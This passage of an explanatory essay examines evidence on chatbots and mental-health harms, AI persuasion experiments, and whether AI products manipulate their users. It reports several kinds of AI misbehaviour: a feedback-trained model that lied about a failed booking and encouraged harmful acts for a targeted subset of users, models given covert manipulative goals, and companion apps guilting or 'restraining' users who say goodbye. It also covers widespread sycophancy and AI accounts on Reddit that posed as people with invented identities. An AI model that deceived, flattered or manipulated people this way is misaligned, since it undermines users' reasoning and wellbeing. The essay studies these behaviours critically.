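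Even if the estimates are accurate, they include people who showed signs of illness whether or not ChatGPT caused it. In a 2022 US government survey, about 1.5% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the previous year. At that rate, 12 million out of 800 million people would make a plan in a year, so 1.2 million showing signs of one in a single week would not be surprising.

### How many people would have died anyway?

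The World Health Organization estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or about 9 in every 100,000. Among a billion chatbot users, that rate implies:

1,000,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 90,000 deaths a year

That is over 1,700 a week, even if chatbots have no effect. If 1 in 100 of these people had told a chatbot about their suicidal thoughts, there would be 900 such transcripts every year. Dozens of lawsuits are therefore compatible both with chatbots causing no additional deaths and with a serious problem. If chatbots raised the suicide rate among their users by 1%, they would cause 900 deaths a year, but the increase would be almost impossible to detect in national statistics.

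The same applies to psychosis. A 2019 meta-analysis by Jongsma and colleagues, *International incidence of psychotic disorders*, found about 27 new cases per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, a billion users would have 270,000 new cases a year. If chatbots caused psychosis in 1 user in 10,000 each year, they would add 100,000 cases, a 37% rise that countries with good health records could check for. At 1 in a million, the rise would be under 0.4%, which is too small to notice.

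### Which comparison would show an effect?

Comparing rates of suicide and psychosis between people who confide in chatbots and people who don't would be misleading. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have turned to it for help with their mental health, compared with almost half of users in severe distress. People who confide in chatbots would therefore have higher rates of suicide and psychosis even if the chatbots were helping them.

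A company could test this better by releasing a safer version of its chatbot to a random half of its users first, then comparing deaths and hospital admissions between the halves. OpenAI has had suitable opportunities, such as a 2025 update that it estimates reduced unsatisfactory responses about suicide and self-harm by 65%. It based that estimate on ChatGPT's responses and did not measure what happened to the users.

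Such a trial could be short. With 400 million people in each half, about 3,000 in each would die by suicide in a month at the general rate, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of around 7%. But OpenAI doesn't know which of its users have died, so researchers would have to link accounts to death records, which raises privacy problems. Withholding a safeguard from half of users would also be hard to defend unless the company was going to release it gradually anyway.

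### What one transcript can show

A single case can still be useful evidence. The base rate matters when all we know is that someone used a chatbot and later died, but a transcript can show, for example, whether the person's delusion began before the conversations, whether the chatbot added to it, and whether the person acted on a specific suggestion.

The man in Shah and Morrin's report refused his medication and cited the chatbot, and the transcript shows the chatbot discouraging him from taking it. We can conclude without a trial that this advice probably contributed to his refusal. The same transcript is poor evidence that ChatGPT caused his mania, because he had taken a large amount of drugs first. Readers also need the whole history, because a few shocking replies may omit the many times the chatbot urged the person to get help, and a few reassuring ones may omit that it later gave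 in to the person.

On this evidence, chatbots have probably worsened delusions in some people, most of whom were already ill or vulnerable. It is much less clear whether they cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well, and nobody knows whether they raise or lower the number of suicides.

### The lawsuits

The first prominent case against Character.AI concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in 2024. His mother alleged that the company's chatbots were addictive and manipulative and had contributed to his death. In May 2025, a federal judge found most of her claims legally arguable and allowed them to proceed, without deciding whether they were true. The company later stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle with her and several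 other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December, the company said that a buyer had bid over $32 million for its platform at auction, subject to court approval, and that the service would keep running. Bankruptcy is not a finding of fault. In the United States, it normally pauses lawsuits against the company, which makes a verdict on any remaining claims less likely.

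The best-known case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, who was 16 when he died in 2025. His parents rely on his conversations with ChatGPT to allege that it encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and relies on the same conversations, saying that he had been suicidal before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

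Many more claims have followed. In November 2025, lawyers filed seven suits against OpenAI that included allegations of delusion, dependence and suicide. In 2026, a man with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). A mother alleged that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's suicide (CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

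Eight American states sued OpenAI in the same week. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the states share lawyers and that their complaints contain large identical passages. The suits are therefore not independent investigations that reached the same conclusion. All of these complaints are allegations, written to win in court.

### Evidence that chatbots help

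Some chatbots appear to improve mental health. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, on 210 American adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. They randomly assigned about half to use it for four weeks and put the rest on a waiting list. Depression fell by over 0.8 standard deviations more among Therabot users than among those waiting, a far larger effect than any of the experiments on leaving social media found.

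A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat because people on it know they aren't getting the treatment. The researchers also monitored Therabot's conversations, which a company with hundreds of millions of users can't do in the same way. The trial was too small to detect rare harms. It also doesn't show that ChatGPT would work as well or as safely, since Spichak reports in *How Does That Large Language Model Make You Feel?* that nobody has tested clinically validated chatbots against general-purpose ones. Many older trials are even less relevant because they tested chatbots that follow a fixed script and can't improvise a reply to a delusion.

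*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika. Thirty of them, or 3%, credited it with halting their suicidal thoughts. They may be right, but the survey has no comparison group, and suicidal thoughts often pass without a chatbot's help. The survey also couldn't include anyone who had died, while wrongful-death lawsuits involve only people who have. Comparing the number of students who credited Replika with the number of lawsuits therefore can't settle whether chatbots prevent more suicides than they cause.

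## How far can AI change what people believe and do?

Some of the harms described so far depend on a chatbot changing someone's mind. For example, a man in hospital refused medication partly because ChatGPT had advised against it. Experiments on tens of thousands of people have measured how much one conversation with a language model can change opinions. Researchers know less about what people then do or how long the change lasts.

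### Persuasion and manipulation

Rational persuasion means changing someone's mind with honest reasons and evidence they can weigh. Manipulation means influencing someone by bypassing or weakening their reasoning, for example by lying or inventing a deadline.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways manipulation can be harmful. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to reason and decide freely, and it occurs even if the attempt to manipulate them fails. Outcome harm comes from what the person ends up believing or doing. For example, a chatbot that frightens a smoker into quitting with made-up statistics does process harm, even though the smoker's health improves. People can also end up worse off without being manipulated, such as when a user loses money on a risky investment after a chatbot gave honest reasons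 for it.

Researchers disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, partly because they define manipulation by different features. Akbulut and colleagues define it by the process. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) emphasises hidden aims, but some philosophers think manipulation can be open, as a guilt trip often is.

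It is also hard to tell whether an emotional appeal is manipulative. Akbulut and colleagues count appeals to fear as a sign of manipulation, yet fear is a reasonable response to an accurate warning about lung cancer. A chatbot that makes dozens of factual claims in a quarter of an hour is hard to classify too, because it seems to be persuading rationally, but nobody can properly weigh that many claims so quickly.

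### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments on this question, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They asked 76,977 British adults how far they agreed with a political statement, had most of them talk to one of 19 language models that argued for it, and then asked again. Across the versions tested, the conversations raised agreement by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. That average could come from everyone moving a little or a few people moving a long way, so it doesn't show what share of people changed sides.

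Many people fear that AI will tailor its arguments to each person's weaknesses, but personalisation increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average and never by more than 1 point. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and trained others on data that included details such as age and party. Even a model with no personal data could respond to whatever the participant said, so the comparison group received some tailoring too. A company that holds years of someone's private conversations would also have far more information to tailor its arguments with. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than generic ones.

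Instructions and training made more difference. Models told to focus on facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers also built a system that generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open models and made a small one, Llama 3.1 8B, at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points.

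Most of the methods that made models more persuasive also led them to make more factual claims, and those claims were less accurate. When the researchers told GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points. In those conversations, the AI made about 22 claims on average, of which 30%, or between six and seven, were inaccurate, compared with about one in the average version. The false claims may be a by-product of these methods rather than what made them persuasive. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

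### AI against human persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled earlier comparisons and found no significant difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. However, the results depended heavily on the model, the subject and the form of the conversation, so the average is weak evidence of how persuasive a strong model can be in a long exchange.

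*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people were paid to answer a quiz while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person, who earned money for succeeding, tried to talk them into the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. People working alone got 70% right. This rose to 82% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders changed accuracy less, to 78% and 62%. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 had no significant overall advantage over the human persuaders from the first study, although it was better than they were at misleading people.

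Those human persuaders were ordinary online workers. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited more skilled persuaders, including professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their own past conversations.

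| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a tournament of online workers | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of people.

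The AI seems to have won because it wrote more, and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Debaters and canvassers usually speak rather than type, so they might do better in person.

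Participants were very poor at noticing false claims. Their judgments of whether a persuader had lied were almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. This makes it harder to regard such conversations as rational persuasion, which requires that people can weigh the evidence they hear.

### Does the truth have an advantage?

The same ability can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to refute that evidence in a conversation lasting about eight minutes. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. Many psychologists had thought that facts could not change such beliefs because the beliefs met emotional needs. In September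 2026, the researchers issued corrected data, which reduced the number of people in the main analysis from 2,190 to 2,044, but both findings held.

AI can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a theory they were unsure about and randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it, with permission to lie. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version with safeguards was about as effective as this one in both directions. Participants rated the AI that promoted conspiracies as more informative than the one that debunked them.

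Debunking the theories had some advantages over promoting them. It was more likely to change someone's belief by 40 points or more, and a newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it still lowered belief by 11.0 points when debunking but raised it by only 4.6 when promoting. However, about nine in ten of the theories were false, so the model could still mislead people with mostly accurate claims. Whether that is manipulation depends on whether a misleading selection of true facts counts as honest evidence.

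### Models with hidden goals

In most of these experiments, researchers told a model to win an argument. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, looked for manipulation instead. They studied 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, who considered a public policy, two investment funds or two health supplements. About a third talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro that had a covert goal, such as promoting the riskier fund, and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a version that had a covert goal but no instructions to manipulate, and was told not to deceive anyone. The rest read cards instead of talking to an AI.

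Because the cards were also one-sided, the experiment measures how much more persuasive a conversation is than biased reading material, not the conversation's total effect.

The researchers used a language model to check Gemini's replies about public policy for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, false urgency and maligning other groups. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only a covert goal. The covert goal alone was therefore enough to produce some apparent manipulation, though a few of the flagged appeals to fear may have been fair warnings.

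Using more manipulative cues did not reliably increase the effect. On public policy, both versions changed more beliefs than the cards did and made people more willing to sign a petition, but the two versions did not differ significantly from each other. The effects were largest in finance, where the more manipulative version had a larger effect on only one of four measures.

On health, neither version of Gemini made people significantly more likely than the cards did to consult an adviser or to give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference that people already had. Participants found Gemini repetitive on this subject. The health cards also looked like reviews from other users, which may have made them more persuasive.

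People changed their beliefs less in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it maligned other groups. The researchers didn't randomise which tactics Gemini used, so it may have appealed to fear when people were already resisting. The study also counts every change of mind, whether an honest or a manipulative argument produced it, so it measures how often Gemini tried to manipulate people more directly than how often it succeeded.

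Sabour and colleagues found much larger effects in a smaller experiment. They gave 233 people hypothetical problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or responding to criticism at work, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants talked to either a neutral version of GPT-4o or one that secretly promoted a harmful option. In the financial problems, people switched to a harmful option in 61% of cases with the manipulative version and 28% with the neutral one, although the paper's abstract gives 36% for the neutral version. In the emotional problems, the rates were 42% and 13%. Adding a list of established psychological tactics to the manipulative version did not make it more effective, much as in the DeepMind study.

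The financial products were imaginary and unbranded, so participants knew little about them beyond a short description and the AI's advice. A real shopper could read reviews or ask a friend. On the other hand, the researchers excluded people with reported mental health conditions, some of whom might be easier to manipulate. In both studies, researchers gave the AI its hidden goals, so neither shows that commercial products manipulate their users.

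### From opinions to actions

Changing an opinion does not necessarily change behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), language models asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, they had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. These conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second, compared with conversations about something unrelated.

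The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most petition signatures. Concentrating on information was among the best approaches for changing opinions but the worst of eight for gaining signatures. It added 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for the best approach, which let the model combine all the tactics. The rankings probably differed because the two effects occurred in different people. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. If so, the AI was mainly getting sympathisers to act, which may matter more to a campaign than winning over its opponents.

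In the experiments with expert persuaders, participants could also give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that used to fundraise for the charity raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

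These are real actions, but they required little of the people who took them, who were in a paid survey. Someone who gives away 21 pence of a bonus might not set up a monthly payment from their own bank account.

### Why the effects may shrink outside the laboratory

Participants in these experiments had agreed to talk, and researchers paid them for their time. In the experiments on opinion with expert persuaders, half of the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more, which is far longer than most people would spend on a political message. Suppose that a campaign contacts a million people and that 2% of them hold a full conversation with its chatbot. If those people move by 12.9 points, the average shift among everyone contacted is:

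0.02 × 12.9 = 0.26 points

Most of that would fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the example, an effect of 1.9 points would leave an average shift of 0.04. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. It isn't clear why reductions in conspiracy belief faded less. Perhaps people keep hearing arguments about taxes and immigration but rarely hear new ones about the moon landing.

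Participants also heard only one side. In an election or a public debate, opponents reply, and they may use the same AI. The 2026 conspiracy experiments suggest that hearing a reply can make a large difference. After GPT-4o had persuaded people of a conspiracy theory, the researchers told them that the model had misled them and gave them a second conversation correcting its false claims. Their belief in the theory then fell below its starting level.

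People may also learn to distrust an AI that misleads them. In the quiz experiment, Claude's lead over the human persuaders started at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point with each question. People who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed its advice less often afterwards.

### Why they may grow

Researchers have mostly tested single conversations between strangers, whereas many people talk to the same chatbot every day. Repeated conversations might renew an effect before it fades, or add to it, but these experiments didn't test that. Messages from friends can be unusually persuasive, and Kirk and colleagues found that people become attached to chatbots that seek a relationship with them. Trust in such a chatbot may not decline as it did in the quiz experiment, where Claude argued for the wrong answer about half of the time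 and people had plenty of chances to notice. A companion chatbot that was honest about nearly everything and misled its user on one subject would be much harder to catch.

The calculation above also assumes that a campaign has to get people to talk to a chatbot. Hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots every week, sometimes to ask about politics. If a company or government changed how a popular chatbot discussed an issue, it could influence the chatbot's users without having to contact them.

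Models may also become more persuasive. Companies have released more capable models since these experiments, and the 2025 results suggest that training a model to persuade can increase its persuasiveness more than making it larger. There may be a limit to how far one conversation can move anyone's opinions, but the experiments haven't established where it is.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

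From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. They ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with millions of members where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. Some included the false claim that the writer was a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For one group of comments, the researchers used a second model to guess the original poster's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts, so that the AI could tailor its argument.

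The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers told the moderators only after they had finished. A university ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. After the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, Reddit threatened legal action, the university issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team agreed not to publish. The researchers argued that the study's importance justified the deception, but members had come to argue with other people, and some had described painful experiences to an account whose own stories were made up. The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts without deceiving anyone.

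According to a draft of the results, the AI's comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments. Nobody had paid the original posters or asked for their attention, so this is some evidence that AI can persuade people outside a survey. The result may not apply to most other places, because people post on r/changemyview to hear opposing arguments. A delta also doesn't show that the person still agreed a week later. The AI could invent whatever life story suited its argument, so the draft can't show whether honest comments would have worked as well.

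## Do AI products manipulate their own users?

In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers gave the model something to argue for. But if a company trains its chatbot on users' approval, or on how long they stay, the chatbot can learn to flatter people or make them feel guilty about leaving, even if nobody at the company told it to or wanted it to.

### How training on approval can go wrong

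Companies first train a language model to predict text and then adjust it using feedback on its replies. Paid raters provide much of this feedback, but users can provide it too, by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training on those clicks works roughly as follows:

1. The model produces varied replies to similar messages, partly at random.
2. Users approve of some replies and disapprove of others.
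3. Training makes the kinds of reply that users approved of more likely.
4. The company releases the adjusted model, collects new feedback and repeats the process.

Nothing in this loop distinguishes a reply that helped someone from one that merely pleased them.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, on feedback from users played by other language models. The model already had ordinary safety training and behaved well in most situations. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal. In another task, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Simulated users tended to give a thumbs-down when they heard about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

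The model also learned to treat users differently. In one version, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the model came to encourage those users while giving the others sensible advice. This earns more reward because a model that treats everyone alike can please at most 98 users in 100, while one that can tell the two groups apart can please all 100. On standard tests for sycophancy, the model that targeted the 2% scored about the same as the original model.

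Williams and colleagues then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the model stopped lying but began talking users out of booking. No real people took part in the experiments, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected manipulation to be rewarded. The experiments are good evidence that feedback can teach a model to manipulate, but they can't show how often commercial training does so.

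Some companies train for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the companion app Chai used a model to predict which replies would keep people talking. Choosing replies this way raised user retention by more than 30%. This increase doesn't prove manipulation, since people also come back to a chatbot that is more fun to talk to.

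### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented failure of this kind in a real product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released in late April 2025. Users, including former OpenAI chief executive Emmett Shear, complained that the model flattered them excessively (VentureBeat's *After GPT-4o backlash, researchers benchmark models on moral endorsement*). OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, according to its own account, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison.

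In a later post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. It thought this and other changes had weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt the model seemed slightly off, but users in a small trial had liked it, and OpenAI released it. User approval is a poor test for sycophancy because users may like a sycophantic model.

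### When users say goodbye

People sometimes say goodbye to a companion chatbot before closing the app, which gives the chatbot a chance to reply. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, audited six popular companion apps. They had GPT-4o hold 200 short conversations with each app, sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" at the end of each one, and checked the reply for guilt, pressure and similar tactics.

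| App | Share of replies that were manipulative |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's average of 37% leaves out Flourish, a wellbeing app, and drops to 31% when Flourish is included. The abstract refers to "real farewells", but no real users took part in the audit.

The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, as human hosts also do. But in 13% of the manipulative replies, the chatbot pretended to restrain the user or implied that they needed its permission to go. It is unclear where these lines come from. Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five apps that used them, despite its history of training for engagement. On Character.AI, users write the characters, and some presumably make them clingy on purpose.

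To measure how long manipulative replies keep people in a chat, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye, and randomly assigned the chatbot's reply. After a neutral goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds on average. If the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds. The other manipulative replies, such as "I exist solely for you, remember?", kept them for 42 to 63 seconds.

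People who stayed did so mostly out of curiosity, annoyance or politeness. The researchers found no sign that enjoyment kept them there, and about three-quarters of those who wrote back repeated that they wanted to leave. But the participants had only just started using this chatbot and were finishing a paid task. Someone who has confided in a companion chatbot for a year might find guilt much harder to resist, or might have learned to ignore it.

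In a further experiment, people who read the guilt-inducing or restraining replies said they would be more likely to quit such an app. The "one more thing" reply had no such effect. Market pressure may therefore discourage companies from using the crudest tactics but not the most effective one.

### The DarkBench audit

In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models from five companies for a wider range of tactics. They wrote 660 prompts, with help from language models, to provoke six kinds of bad behaviour, and had three models judge the replies. The tested models showed the behaviour each prompt was meant to provoke 48% of the time. They tried to befriend the user, often by misrepresenting what a chatbot is, in 77% of the relevant replies, and were sycophantic in 13%.

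The 48% figure doesn't measure how often ordinary users encounter manipulation, because the prompts were meant to provoke it. One of the six categories also covers harmful content that a user asks for, such as advice on committing a crime, which isn't manipulation of the user. The differences between models are more informative. The overall rate ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, and models from the same company tended to behave alike, so companies probably have some control over the rate. All of these models are now old, and the tests didn't include the system prompts that companies use in their products.

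### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how sycophancy affects people who ask for personal advice. They first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, and reported that the models endorsed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The figure appears to be in percentage points, since on everyday questions human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models about 87%. On Reddit posts where other members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

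The models also endorsed harmful actions, such as faking a supervisor's signature, in 47% of the replies that clearly took a side. The typical model took a side on about 1,400 of the 6,560 actions, so it explicitly endorsed roughly a tenth of the total.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one willing to disagree. Those who had the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 1 point higher on a seven-point scale of how much they were in the right. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were about 1.5 to 2.7 times as large when people read a single reply about an imaginary conflict.

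These experiments had no group that received no advice, so some of the difference could come from the other chatbot persuading people to apologise, rather than from the sycophantic one discouraging them. The researchers also measured what people intended to do, without checking whether they later apologised. In a real quarrel, one side's account isn't enough to establish who was right, so becoming more confident isn't always a mistake. But a chatbot that agrees with almost everyone gives people little help in working out who is wrong.

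### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Newer models are still sycophantic. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models in longer conversations and found that GPT-6 Astra was sycophantic in 27.4% of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64.4%. About a third of the failures across all eight models were severe. Nearly all the failures came after the first reply, so a single-question test would miss most of them.

A system prompt that told the models to stick to facts cut these rates to 3.1% and 7.4%. It also made most of the models worse at supporting people when support was appropriate, and about half of those new failures were severe. Companies can therefore reduce sycophancy quickly, but a crude fix can make a chatbot cold towards someone who deserves sympathy. Anthropic reports a milder trade-off in Claude Sonnet 5, which is much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more often discouraging or moralising.

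*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and Opus 5 averaged 1.77 in Anthropic's own audit, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. Anthropic counts only excessive praise, agreement or apology that the user didn't ask for, so these scores can't be compared with the *FIGS* percentages.

It is uncertain whether the problem is shrinking overall. The Russian news report *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (Gubailovsky) describes a Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models. Nearly half of the weaknesses had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but sycophancy was one of three that had grown. In November, a study by UNESCO and University College London found that users could quickly talk popular models out of established scientific facts (BusinessGreen, *'Sycophantic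 by design'*, 2026).

### Advertising and sales

Advertising gives a company a more direct reason to steer its users. Microsoft began putting advertisements in its Bing chatbot in 2023. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose which advertisements they see. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, for American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. It said the advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers and would be labelled and shown separately from them. OpenAI had already introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, with sellers paying a fee on each sale.

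If companies paid to influence a chatbot's answers, users might not notice, which would make this more worrying than ordinary labelled advertisements under an answer. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested this on 179 people with a chatbot that worked product recommendations into its replies. Participants struggled to spot the advertisements and rated replies with unlabelled ones more highly. Once they learned what the chatbot had been doing, they found it manipulative and intrusive.

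Chatbots can also favour their makers when no advertiser is involved. In DarkBench, models favoured their own company or its products in 29% of the relevant replies. The rate was over 60% for GPT-4 and GPT-4o and 1% for Mistral 7B. Kran and colleagues conclude that some models are "explicitly designed" to do this, but an audit of replies can't show what the designers intended. A model might also praise its maker because its training data contained such praise.

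### The case against calling it manipulation

One objection is that manipulation requires intent. Akbulut and colleagues define it as deliberately getting around someone's reasoning, and it is doubtful whether a language model does anything deliberately. *AI Deception* (2025), a research survey, avoids the problem by defining deception by its effects. A system deceives if it leads someone to believe something false and act on it in a way that benefits the system. A chatbot that says "I need you" to stop someone leaving seems to qualify. The company may not have intended this at first, but lack of intent is a weaker excuse once the company has measured the effect and kept the feature.

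Users also seem to like being flattered. In an earlier version of their paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies about 9% higher. Participants also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. It isn't necessarily patronising to call a product manipulative when customers prefer it, because these participants didn't know that the researchers had set the chatbot to agree with them, and people can want something they would rather not want. Knox and colleagues give the example of handing a cigarette to someone who craves one but is trying to quit.

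Finally, people do all of this to each other. Shop assistants flatter customers, and friends sometimes soften the truth. One researcher at MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, compares sycophantic AI to a friend, whose advice people may follow more readily if it is kind. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues partly support the comparison, since sycophantic advice had similar effects whether participants thought it came from a person or an AI. But most human advisers flatter less than AI does, and they aren't available to millions of people at any hour.

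I think the guilt-inducing farewells are manipulation. The user has already decided to leave, and the chatbot responds with a false claim about its own needs instead of a reason to stay. Sycophancy is less clear. It can mislead people badly, but much of it resembles the encouragement of a friend who has heard only one side of the story.

### What the law prohibits

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only when the techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and when that decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate clause bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, with the same threshold of harm.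 Companies that break Article 5 face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A company can't escape the ban simply by saying that it meant no harm, because the law covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those with that aim. The threshold of significant harm is harder to meet. The Act's preamble refers to important effects on physical or psychological health or on finances, and says that harm can accumulate over time. Suppose that a companion app used the "one more thing" reply every evening, and that it worked as well each time as it did in the experiment:

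82 extra seconds × 365 = about 8 hours a year

Few people would call that significant harm. A regulator would have a stronger case if a chatbot used guilt to keep a suicidal teenager away from their family, but would still have to show that its tactics were likely to contribute to the harm. Experiments are unlikely to show whether a tactic crosses the threshold, because researchers can't ethically cause participants significant harm. Mainly for that reason, Akbulut and colleagues also counted milder outcomes as harmful.

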